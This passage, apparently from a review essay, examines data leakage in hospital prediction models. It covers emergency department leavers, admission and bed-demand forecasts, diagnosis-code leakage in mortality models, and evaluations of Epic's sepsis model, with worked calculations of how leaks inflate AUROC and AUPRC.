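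The difference matters because Sarty turned the results into simple rules for spotting children at risk in real time. If a rule referred to a total stay of two hours, a nurse could not apply it to a child who had been there for two hours, because the child might stay for another four. Wilson reports 97% recall and 87% sensitivity, which are the same measure, so at least one figure must describe something else. Without a definition of length of stay, neither figure is good evidence that the model would work in a waiting room.

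*A Study of "Left Before Treatment Complete" Emergency Department Patients* (Ahmed, Aram and Tutun, 2022) raises a similar question. It used 478,212 visits to a hospital in the US Midwest and reported an AUROC of 0.875. The outcome combines patients who left unseen with those who left against medical advice, some of whom had already seen a doctor. Waiting time is one of the inputs, and it has a value for every visit, although about a quarter of the values for vital signs and triage scores are missing. For patients who never saw a doctor, something else must have marked the end of the wait, presumably the recorded departure. For patients who saw a doctor and left later, waiting time is a legitimate input once the wait is over. The model therefore seems to use waiting time legitimately for some patients but not for others.

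Ravid and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting only at fixed times. Their data cover 150,959 visits over two years, and 2.17% of the patients left without being seen. Patients wore wristbands with radio tags, and readers in the ceiling recorded when they actually left the waiting room. The researchers divided each wait into the first 30 minutes and the rest. One model predicts once, on arrival. Another predicts again at 30 minutes for patients who are still waiting, using the current number of people in the room and the number who arrived, went in for treatment or gave up during the past half hour. Its waiting-time feature records only the time already waited when the prediction is made, which is either 0 or 30 minutes.

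In a final four-month test, the updating model missed about half as many leavers as the arrival-only model, without extra false alarms. The results are preliminary, but they support the idea that much of the useful information appears during the wait. The wristbands also made the training data more accurate. Hospital records alone would show a patient who left after 20 minutes as still waiting at 30 minutes, so the model would train on "predictions" for someone who had already gone.

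The researchers dropped the 8% of leavers who had no wristband exit time, but a hospital using the design live could not do this because it would not know in advance who would leave. The crowding features also depend on accurate exit times. Without wristbands, the live count of people in the room would include some who had left unnoticed, so it would not match the count in the training data.

A hospital can also forecast how many patients will leave unseen, instead of which ones. *A Machine Learning Strategy to Predict the Number of High-Acuity Children* (Kappy, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this with 512,616 visits to Children's National between 2018 and 2024. Every hour, its models estimate how many children in the three most urgent triage levels will arrive in the next eight hours and then leave unseen. Eight hours is a typical shift, so managers can still call in staff. The models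 use only past data and the state of the department at the time of prediction. The researchers trained them on earlier years and tested them on the following one, because each prediction draws on up to a week of earlier data and a random split would have mixed past and future.

Their two best models reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 when predicting whether two or more such children would leave. A model based only on the number of patients in the department reached 0.79, but at the chosen threshold it identified only 22% of the high-risk periods, against 43% for XGBoost. Even XGBoost missed more than half of these periods, so the forecast is far from a complete warning system.

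This design changes which disposition data a model may use. One input is the number of admitted patients still waiting in the department for a ward bed, which comes from admission decisions that staff have already recorded for other patients. The admission decision for a child who has not yet arrived would be a leak.

Working with totals also avoids leakage from missing values in the individual records. All 487,170 children who stayed had a triage score, but 2,331 of the 25,446 who left did not, because they left before a nurse assigned one. In a model of individual patients, a blank score would identify a leaver with certainty. Ethnicity was also unknown for 8.7% of leavers and only 2.4% of the others, probably because staff had less time to complete the leavers' registration, but a developer could easily mistake this difference for a characteristic of the families.

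Children's National now uses hourly predictions to decide when to call in a surge team of a nurse and a physician. The Children's Hospital Association reports that the rate of leaving unseen fell by 70% over three years, and by 60% on the busiest days. The account includes no comparison group, so the extra staff might have reduced the rate without a model. Children's National's *Predicting risk before it becomes harm in the pediatric ED* still lists prospective validation as future work. Success also makes later testing harder, because if a surge team arrives and the children stay, the record shows a false alarm even though the prediction may have been right.

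### Dropping the patients who left

Many developers of admission models exclude patients who left without being seen. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained models on 620,729 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments and tested them on 183,789 visits from 2024. They excluded these patients, along with transfers to other hospitals and patients dead on arrival. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.870. In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) applied the same exclusions at the Phoenix site alone and reached an AUROC of 0.891.

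All the inputs in these studies come from triage, and the test visits come from a later year than the training visits. Excluding patients who did not wait still relies on later information, because a triage nurse does not know who will walk out. The models therefore estimate the chance of admission for a patient who stays, while the hospital would run them on every patient at triage.

In the 1,000-visit example, dropping the 70 leavers leaves 930 visits and 300 admissions. A model trained on these visits predicts 323 admissions from the next 1,000 arrivals, the same number as a model given the label, because both learn the admission rate among people who stayed. A developer who correctly removes the label from the inputs can therefore reintroduce the same error by excluding the patients who left.

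Excluding the leavers can raise or lower AUROC, but the effect is small. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.80 for admitted patients against those who went home after treatment. If the leavers are mostly young people with minor complaints, the model might rank admitted patients above them 90% of the time. Including the leavers would then give an AUROC of (630 × 0.80 + 70 × 0.90) / 700 = 0.81, so excluding them lowers it slightly. If many leavers are seriously ill and the model ranks admitted patients above them only 60% of the time, including them gives 0.78, so excluding them raises it.

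Patients who leave seem to be mostly easy cases to predict. In Ottawa, the adjusted odds of leaving fell by about 20% with each additional ten years of age. At Children's National, 22% of leavers were in the three most urgent triage levels, compared with 49% of the children who stayed. So excluding leavers probably did little to inflate the Mayo models' AUROCs.

Precision and calibration are more of a concern. At its chosen threshold, the three-site model flagged 79% of admitted patients and 22% of discharged ones, and 63% of its flags were correct. If those rates applied to the example and the model also flagged 22% of the patients who did not wait, the share of correct flags would fall to about 61%.

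The three-site model at first predicted too many admissions, so Brown and colleagues corrected its probabilities using visits held back from training. The correction removed almost all of the overall bias on the 2024 test visits, but both sets of visits excluded leavers. Of the test patients, 32.3% were admitted, the same share as among the 930 in the example. If 7% of arrivals at these hospitals leave unseen, the corrected model would still predict too many admissions in live use, and the test would not show this.

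The other two exclusions have different effects. Staff know on arrival that a patient is dead, so leaving out those visits does no harm. But they usually don't yet know at triage whether a patient will be transferred. Transferred patients are often as ill as admitted ones, yet they do not take a ward bed at the first hospital. This would make them hard cases for the model, so removing them probably inflates its AUROC.

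The best argument for excluding patients who leave before being assessed is that nobody knows whether they needed a bed. In 2023 a 12-year-old girl left Children's National after waiting four hours. She came back by ambulance the same day with undiagnosed diabetes and spent days in intensive care. Her first visit would count as "not admitted", so a model trained on it would learn that a child with her symptoms does not need a bed. Excluding such visits is reasonable if the model is meant to estimate who would be admitted after a proper assessment. This assumes that patients who leave resemble those who stay with the same triage data, which is hard to check because the patients who left were never assessed.

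A bed manager needs the chance that a patient will both stay and be admitted. The developer can train on the patients who stayed and then adjust the result:

P(admitted) = P(stays) × P(admitted if stays)

For all patients in the example, this gives 0.93 × 0.323 = 0.30, which restores the correct total. For a single patient with a 50% chance of admission if they stay and a 20% chance of leaving, it gives 40%. The chance of leaving must come from a model that itself uses only information available at triage.

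The exclusion also matters less where few people leave. At the 2.17% rate that Ravid and colleagues found, the expected number of admissions would rise only from 300 to 307. Patients who leave before triage (1.6% of visits in Ottawa) are not a problem for a model that runs at the end of triage, because it would never make a prediction for them.

A study can also keep leavers in the main analysis and remove them only as a check. Vallée (2026), in *Patient-level, Temporal, and Dynamic Operational Indicators of Emergency Department Prolonged Length*, planned this for a model of stays longer than eight hours at a French hospital. The two versions that predict on arrival keep leavers whose times are valid, and the better one has an AUROC of 0.761. A third version, meant for use after triage, adds the time to first contact with a physician and reaches 0.804. But it requires a valid value for that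 time, which a patient who left unseen should not have. The third version therefore seems to exclude these patients through missing data, and part of the improvement may come from testing on different patients.

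## Leakage in forecasts of admissions and bed demand

To plan next week's staffing, a hospital needs to know how many patients will come, not which ones. These forecasts use one row per day instead of one per visit, so they have no disposition field to delete. But the daily counts are computed from patient records, and a count can be unavailable at forecast time for the same reason as the field it was computed from.

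### From patient fields to daily counts

To forecast daily admissions, a developer makes a row for each past day, with that day's count as the target. The inputs include the weekday, public holidays and the weather. The most useful inputs are often earlier counts, such as those from the day before or the same day a week earlier, or an average over the previous week or two. A model can learn from these rows that Mondays are busy, or that a busy fortnight tends to continue.

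A day's count is complete only when the hospital knows the relevant field for every patient who came that day. To count the most complex cases among 54 admissions, it must also know that the other patients don't belong in the count. The storage time of the count is therefore the latest storage time among the 54:

*t*<sub>count</sub> = max(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>54</sub>)

If each patient's field has a 90% chance of being on file by the forecast day, independently of the others, the chance that the count for all 54 patients is complete is 0.9<sup>54</sup>, or about 0.3%. A partial count may still be useful, but the model was trained on complete ones.

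| Input | When the hospital has it | Usable the next morning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, public holiday | Long in advance | Yes |
| Weather on past days | End of each day | Yes |
| Weather on the days to be forecast | After those days | Only as a weather forecast |
| Admissions, in total or by ward | When the day's last patient has gone to a ward or home | Nearly complete |
| Admissions by DRG complexity | When coders finish the last patient's stay | No |

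### Seven days of demand at an Australian hospital

Antczak, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms*, used all of these inputs except possibly the third. Their data cover 2017 to 2021 at an Australian referral hospital and give each admitted patient's ward, DRG (the billing class that coders assign after discharge) and date of arrival in the ED. They counted patients per day in eight ward categories and divided each category into major complexity and everything else. An average day had 53.7 admissions, 16.3 of them of major complexity. The division is useful because a bed manager's workload depends on how much care patients need as well as how many there are.

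Each forecast uses the previous 14 days to predict the next seven. The researchers compared XGBoost with an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) and SARIMAX (a statistical model that combines past values, a weekly pattern and outside variables such as the weather). They tested all three on the last 180 days of data, starting on 5 July 2021. Their baseline repeats the count from one week earlier. The errors below are the average number of patients per day by which each forecast was too high or too low.

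| Forecast | All admissions | Major complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.14 | 5.47 |
| XGBoost | 6.63 | 4.14 |
| LSTM | 6.88 | 4.49 |
| SARIMAX | 7.28 | 3.77 |

For all admissions, the past counts pose little problem because the hospital usually knows within a day or so how many of Monday's arrivals it admitted. XGBoost's error of 6.63 is therefore probably close to what it would achieve in live use. But all three models missed sudden surges. In their worst weeks they were off by 14 to 16 patients a day because their forecasts stayed too close to the recent average.

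### When a complexity count becomes available

The complexity counts take much longer. IHACPA, the body that maintains the Australian DRGs, explains in its fact sheet *Australian Refined Diagnosis Related Groups overview and Version 11.0 development* (2022) that the complexity level comes mainly from a score based on the diagnoses of the whole episode. Some classes also depend on how long a treatment lasted. One class of major complexity requires at least 336 hours (14 days) on a ventilator, so practically no patient who arrived within the model's 14-day window could have met that condition by the forecast day.

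Coding then adds further delay. Antczak and colleagues do not name the hospital, but they obtained approval from the Tasmanian Health Service to use the data. The Tasmanian Department of Health's *Tasmanian Health Service 2021-22 Service Plan* (2021), which covered the whole test period, set a target of coding every admitted stay within 42 days of the patient's departure. The department's *Tasmanian Health Service Annual Service plan 2023-24* (2023) kept that target.

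Suppose the hospital makes a forecast on 1 November 2021, using data from 18 to 31 October. The 78-year-old woman from the earlier example arrives on 18 October and goes home on 27 October. Coders can finish her record as late as 8 December and still meet the coding target, a month after the forecast week has ended.

The model's inputs, including its 14-day averages, cover only about the previous four weeks, so a hospital could meet its coding target and still have no complexity level for any patient in them. The target is an upper limit, and coders probably finish many stays much sooner. But the stays coded first are unlikely to be typical, because complex patients tend to stay longer. An early count would probably miss a larger share of major cases than of minor ones.

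### The case for using DRGs anyway

Antczak and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call DRGs "administrative labels finalized at discharge" but use them to represent what clinicians know soon after arrival, because they consider the two strongly correlated.

This argument is stronger than it needs to be to defend the target. A target can arrive late because the developer needs it only for training and testing, and the final DRG is a reasonable measure of how much care a patient required. The inputs are harder to defend because the model learned from final codes. Clinicians often know on the first day that a patient will need a great deal of care, and a hospital could count such patients every evening, but that count would come from early assessments. The burn code discussed earlier had the same problem.

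In support, Antczak and colleagues cite *Early prediction of diagnostic-related groups and estimation of hospital cost* (Liu, Capurro and colleagues, 2021), which tested how well a model could predict DRGs from the notes of intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. After the first day in intensive care, predictions for individual patients were poor. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.27 for one US DRG system and 0.24 for another. Across groups of patients, many of the errors cancelled out, and the predicted average cost weight was off by 2.4% in the first system and 12.8% in the second.

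This gives the argument some support, because a forecast of counts does not need every patient's DRG to be right. But the larger error came from the system with finer grades of severity, which is closer to what Antczak and colleagues need. Its estimates also remained somewhat too low after the first day. Liu and colleagues averaged over at least 200 patients, whereas the Australian hospital admitted about 16 patients of major complexity a day, and in neurology only one every four days. Their results are a good reason to try building counts from early notes, but they don't justify using final codes instead.

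### How much accuracy the late counts add

This leak is milder than a disposition field in a triage model, because last week's complexity counts do not contain next week's. The SARIMAX result suggests that the late counts add little. Antczak and colleagues fitted that model once, on the training period, and then "generated one-step-ahead forecasts recursively" through the 180 test days. This could mean that each forecast used the actual count from the day before, in which case SARIMAX used counts from inside the week it was supposed to predict, and its score is too good. It could also mean that each forecast used the model's own previous forecast, in which case SARIMAX used no counts from the test period.

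The second reading fits the results better. For all patients admitted under emergency medicine, SARIMAX had an error of 7.14, against 4.39 for the baseline, which used last week's count. SARIMAX probably would not have done so much worse than the baseline if it had received yesterday's actual count, but it could have if its forecasts had drifted for months. If this reading is right, SARIMAX made the best forecast of major complexity, with an error of 3.77, without using any complexity counts from the test period, while XGBoost and the LSTM used recent counts and did worse. Late coding would then have affected only the last weeks of SARIMAX's training data.

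A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the counts vary independently around a steady average for each weekday. The baseline's error then combines two random deviations, last week's and this week's, so it is about √2 times the error of forecasting the average. Dividing 5.47 by √2 gives 3.87. A weekday average from months-old, fully coded records might therefore do almost as well as SARIMAX, though it would do worse if demand had since shifted. It would also be a fairer baseline, because the hospital would not have last week's complexity counts either.

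The greater risk is in live use. In the test data, the seven-day average of major cases is about 16. If coders had finished only three of each day's 16 cases, the input would be 3, and XGBoost would produce a forecast suited to an exceptionally quiet week. A developer could avoid this by using only complexity counts that are at least two or three months old, or by counting something staff record on arrival, such as the triage category. A developer could also model the incomplete records directly. *Estimation of patient flow in hospitals using up-to-date data* (Garcia-Vicuña, López-Cheda and colleagues, 2023) does this for pandemic bed forecasts, with a method that allows for patients whose stays have not yet ended.

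### The pandemic months and the weather

Admissions fell sharply early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Antczak and colleagues replaced the counts from those months with synthetic ones. They fitted Prophet, a forecasting model from Meta, to each series using "only the non-COVID data", then added random variation to its estimates. They don't make clear whether those data included the 180 test days.

A forecaster on 5 July 2021 could legitimately fill the 2020 pandemic gap using all data up to 4 July, including data from after the gap. But if Prophet was fitted to the test days too, the synthetic counts would leak the level and trend of those days into the training data. The effect is probably small, because the synthetic days are only part of the training period, and it would be easy to check by refitting Prophet without the last 180 days.

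SARIMAX may have a similar problem with weather, because it uses the outside variables for the day it is predicting. Antczak and colleagues describe only observed weather, so the model probably received that day's actual temperature and wind, when a live forecaster would have only a weather forecast. XGBoost and the LSTM avoid this problem because they used weather from the previous 14 days.

### Why the attribution plot could not show the delay

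Antczak and colleagues also used SHAP to measure how much each input influenced XGBoost's forecasts, and found that recent average arrivals were among the strongest. They ran this analysis only for total admissions, where the past counts are legitimate inputs. They refer to it when discussing the results for major complexity, but it provides no evidence about the complexity counts.

Running SHAP on the complexity forecasts would probably not have exposed the problem either. One would expect a recent average to rank at the top in almost any forecast of daily counts. SHAP uses only the values in the table, which doesn't record when each one became final, so an average that was complete by the next morning would look the same in the plot as one that took two months. To find the difference, someone has to ask how the hospital produces the count.

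### Forecasts that add up live predictions

The London forecasts by King and colleagues start with the patients in the ED at the time of the forecast. Bed planners asked for forecasts at 06:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 22:00, covering admissions in the next four and eight hours. At each of these times, the system retrieves the current records and estimates each patient's probability of admission, using a model chosen by how long the patient has been there.

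The system then combines the patients' probabilities of admission. For three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected number of admissions is the sum, 1.6. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three need a bed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%, so two beds have a 91% chance of being enough. The system also estimates how likely each admission is to happen within the four- or eight-hour window, and uses past counts to allow for patients who have not yet arrived.

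King and colleagues tested the eight-hour forecast made at 16:00 on 97 pre-pandemic days. On average, it missed by 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for the hospital's usual method, a six-week rolling average. These errors can't be compared with the Australian ones, which cover whole days up to a week ahead. A sum over current patients can't replace a weekly forecast, because most of next week's patients have not arrived yet.

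Leakage is easier to prevent in this design because the developer can apply the availability rule to each patient's fields, and the live data feed can't supply a code that nobody has entered. But any leak that remains can do more damage in a total, because random errors for individual patients tend to cancel while a shared bias adds up. For example, training without the patients who left raised the expected admissions from 300 to 323. King and colleagues also excluded patients who discharged themselves, so their models could have a similar bias. Their eight-hour forecasts were slightly too low, not too high, but the test data excluded the same patients and so can't show whether the models have this bias.

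The team has since released the method as a software package, *patientflow* (King, Gillham and colleagues, 2025). UCL CORU's *4b. Predict emergency demand*, part of the package's documentation, forecasts bed demand by specialty at the same hospital, assuming that the ED meets its four-hour targets. Because it estimates the beds patients would need if the department ran on time, its forecasts are hard to score against actual admissions.

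Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, use admission forecasts to request beds. In their simplest policy, the ED adds up its patients' admission probabilities at regular intervals, compares the sum with the number of beds it has already requested, and requests the shortfall. If the sum is 12.4 and the ED has requested nine beds, it asks for three more. A patient whom doctors have already decided to admit counts as 1, because that decision is on record.

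In simulations based on a large ED, the more elaborate policies reduced the average time that admitted patients waited for a bed by 30–70%. Because the bed requests are not tied to named patients, the policies work best where most wards can take most patients.

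## How much leaking fields inflate results, and what happens in live use

Most measurements of leakage come from inpatient care, where models usually predict death in hospital and the leaks are usually diagnosis codes, procedures and length of stay. Few comparable figures exist for disposition fields at triage, but the inpatient results give an idea of how large the effect can be and which metrics reveal it.

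### Predicting death from diagnosis codes alone

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict death in hospital from the ICD codes of the same stay alone, without vital signs, blood results or medicines. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They split the data by admission date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set, so repeat patients could not inflate the scores.

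All three models scored very high, with an AUROC of 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Ramadan and colleagues point out that published models trained on the same database scored lower, even though they also used much of the rest of the record.

The most influential codes suggest why. Logistic regression gives each code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death if the other codes stay the same. The odds ratio was 390 for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. For a patient with a 2% risk of death, the palliative care code alone would raise the risk to 67%, and the cardiac arrest code alone to 82%. A patient with the brain death code has already died, so that code is not a risk factor.

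The exact order of these codes means little. The 95% confidence interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948, and an odds ratio does not reflect how many patients have the code. A few deaths among patients with a rare code can produce a large ratio, which is probably why transient visual loss (96) and acute sinusitis (37) are in the top 20.

For the other two models, the researchers used each software library's default ranking. The random forest's Gini importance measures how well splits on a feature separate deaths from survivors, and XGBoost's gain measures how much such splits improve the fit. Palliative care ranked first and "do not resuscitate" status second in the random forest, while in XGBoost "do not resuscitate" status ranked first and palliative care fourth. None of these rankings uses SHAP.

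Superficial corneal injury unexpectedly ranked 17th by gain in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code would signal survival. But corneal injuries are also a risk of deep sedation, so the code could instead signal a higher risk of death. Gain doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, so we can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right.

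The study never retrained a model without the late codes, so 0.97 does not measure inflation. Doctors already knew about some of the coded conditions on the first day, and a model with vital signs and blood results would predict many of the deaths without any codes. The study shows that final codes are enough to identify most deaths, but not how much they add to a typical published model.

Ramadan and colleagues found that studies commonly predict an event during an admission using ICD codes from that same admission. They searched for papers that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year and read down the list until they had 100 prediction studies. Of these, 92 predicted an event in the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs. The sample covers well-cited work on two public databases, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.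 The researchers suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as bad, but say they have no evidence for this.

### Retraining without the leak

Retraining the same model without the suspect inputs and comparing the scores measures inflation more directly. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using ten kinds of model and 442,067 responses to a US telephone survey. The models predicted which respondents had reported a past heart attack. Two of the 39 inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, tend to follow from heart disease that doctors have already found.

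In intensive care, Uddin and colleagues retrained two versions of their neural network after they found the total length of stay among its inputs. Bao and colleagues made a similar comparison for deaths in MIMIC-IV, with predictions made 24 hours after admission. Their leaking inputs were procedures, length of stay and laboratory results from later in the stay. They also cite figures from their separate manuscript on inpatient deaths.

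| Comparison | Outcome and frequency | AUROC with the leak → without | AUPRC with the leak → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, XGBoost | Past heart attack, 5.7% | 0.893 → 0.843 | 0.428 → 0.264 |
| Uddin and colleagues, better network | Death in hospital, about 13% | 0.853 → 0.834 | Not given |
| Bao and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Death in hospital, 2.0% | Falls by 0.07 | Falls by 0.38 |
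| Bao and colleagues, separate manuscript | Death in hospital, about 2% | Not given | 0.444 → 0.242 |

In the survey, removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. The best and worst of the ten models were then less than 0.005 apart, so the two inputs mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. However, the survey does not record whether the angina or the heart attack came first. Angina often comes first, and in those cases it is a risk factor, so part of the lost AUROC may reflect legitimate prediction rather than leakage. The same doubt applies to a previous stroke, whose removal lowered AUROC by about another 0.008.

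The leak's estimated effect in the intensive care result, 0.02, is slightly larger than the effect the earlier paper reported as its main finding, an advantage of about 0.015 for one network design over the other. The estimate is rough because the researchers rescaled some inputs at the same time as they removed the leak. They write that it "bounds rather than isolates" the leak's effect. Even "bounds" may be too strong, because the effect was larger than 0.02 if the rescaling improved the corrected model.

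The 0.242 in the last row may still be too high. It comes from a model using variables that Bao and colleagues call admission-consistent, which in their Chinese hospital data include diagnoses marked as present on admission. If coders assign that mark after discharge, as they do in the United States, the "clean" model still uses some information from after admission, and the true inflation would be larger than the gap between 0.444 and 0.242.

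Codes from earlier encounters are usually the safest to use, but they can also leak. Models of suicide risk often use past suicide attempts to predict the next one, and they identify both from ICD codes. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, read the notes behind 1,015 pairs of consecutive codes and found that in 82.3% of pairs, both codes referred to the same attempt. For example, a patient might get one code in the emergency department and another on the ward the next day. If the second code is treated as a new attempt, the model's input already includes the event it is meant to predict.

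The researchers chose patients whose codes were close together, so 82.3% is higher than one would expect in general. The share was still 71% in a second sample without that restriction. The researchers did not measure how much this inflates a model's score.

### Why AUPRC can jump while AUROC barely moves

Suppose a model ranks 100 inpatients by risk, and two of them die. Without any leaking field, it puts the two deaths in 5th and 10th place. Four survivors rank above the first death and eight above the second, so the model gets 12 of the 196 pairs wrong:

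AUROC = 184/196 = 0.94

AUPRC = (1/5 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.20

Now the developer adds a late code that moves the patient in 5th place to 1st and changes nothing else. The model gets eight pairs wrong instead of 12:

AUROC = 188/196 = 0.96

AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.60

The patient overtook only four of the 98 survivors, so AUROC, which counts all survivors equally, hardly changes. But those four were at the top of the list, where AUPRC is most sensitive. Moving the patient from fifth to first raised the precision at the first death from 20% to 100%. Late codes such as brain death have this effect because they move some of the patients who died straight to the top.

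Other leaks would raise AUPRC very little. The "did not wait" label moves patients who were not admitted to the bottom of the ranking, but most of them were probably far from the top already. AUPRC also has less room to rise when the outcome is common. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, so a perfect model scores 50 times higher than guessing when 2% of patients die, but only about three times higher when 30% are admitted. An admission model can therefore contain a leak without a large change in either measure.

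Bao and colleagues also calculated net benefit, the share of patients the model correctly flags minus a penalty for false alarms, which is closer to what a hospital cares about. If staff act on any risk above 5%, they accept up to 19 false alarms for each death correctly predicted, so a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a correct flag. In MIMIC-IV, the net benefit at this threshold was 0.0138 with the leak and 0.0085 without it. Since 2.0% of patients died, the highest possible value is 0.020. The leaking model therefore seemed to deliver 69% of the possible benefit, and the retrained one delivered about 43%.

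### Blank, defaulted and late values

Retraining without the leaking field shows how much the field inflated the test score, but not how the original model would perform in a hospital. The original model still takes the field as an input, but the field hasn't been filled in yet when the model makes its prediction. It would probably do worse than the retrained model, because it learned to rely on the field and gave other inputs less weight.

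Its probabilities would be wrong too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inpatients die, and coders give a late code to 12 of the 20 and to eight survivors. Of the 980 patients without the code, eight died, so the model learns that a blank means a risk of 0.8%. On the ward every patient's code is blank, so the model will predict about eight deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 20, unless other inputs make up the difference. The "did not wait" label caused the opposite error. It led to too many predicted admissions, because a blank in that field meant that the patient had stayed.

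The Bin Tareaf, Uddin and Bao teams each retrained their models, so their results do not measure this further loss. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that use a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022.

Some live systems replace a blank with a default. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. If a patient had no entry for oxygen treatment, the system defaulted to room air, which is right for most people. But suppose paramedics bring in the 78-year-old woman on oxygen and the nurse records it half an hour later. Until then, the model's inputs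 would include a good oxygen level and no sign that she needs treatment to maintain it. A developer who trains on finished records, where the entry is complete, would never see the problem.

Other inputs arrive late. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of Epic's model in live use at four US health systems. During the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable for patients without a blood count, so Epic advises evaluators to ignore those scores. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

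The blood count is a legitimate input, so this isn't leakage. But the published AUROC leaves out these patients, even though the model could not help them. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers that figure to 54% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, which had the fewest exclusions, and to 42% at the University of Michigan, which had the most.

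### Sepsis predictions before and after clinicians act

Doubts about the first version of Epic's sepsis model began with *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The study tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined when the model predicted sepsis well. They used its scores, updated every 20 minutes, from 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

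| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flag was correct about as often as a random choice of patient would be. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

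The model's inputs are a plausible explanation. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, the first version used antibiotics as predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the Michigan study, said in a news release that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) adds that such data can reach the record too late to help with treatment. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

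Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, but it does not break the availability rule, because the antibiotic order was already on file when the model used it. The prediction was valid but told the doctor little. The study is strong evidence that a high AUROC can come from late predictions, but only indirect evidence about fields that do not exist yet when the model makes its prediction.

The method also exaggerates the fall from 0.87 to 0.62. A longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score, and patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, against 86 for the others. If a useless model produced an independent random number every hour, the highest number would come from the longer stay 268/(268 + 86) of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.76. Patients met the sepsis criteria after a median of only five hours, and cutting off their scores there would give the same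 model an AUROC of 5/(5 + 86), or about 0.05. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the bias is much smaller, but it still adds to the reported fall.

The further drop to 0.47 is also hard to attribute only to the loss of clinicians' orders, because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data of every kind. Kamran and colleagues recognised this, and found significantly fewer orders on file at the first sign of treatment than when patients met the criteria. The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 for scores from before an order for fluids.

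The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before the patients met the sepsis criteria. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROCs were only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. This is fairly good evidence that the new version can identify patients before clinicians visibly respond. But clinicians were seeing its alerts, and an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

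Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores. Using the same definition of sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.89, which did not decline when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But they dated the onset of sepsis from the earliest culture or antibiotic. Scores from before onset were therefore nearly the same as scores from before these orders, so the comparison could hardly have shown a decline.

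When only scores from before the first lactate order were used, the AUROC fell to 0.75, but the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Worse predictions alone should have lowered the AUPRC too. The cut-off probably also changed which patients were counted, leaving patients who were more alike and more likely to have sepsis, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in AUROC reflects lost information about clinicians' suspicions.

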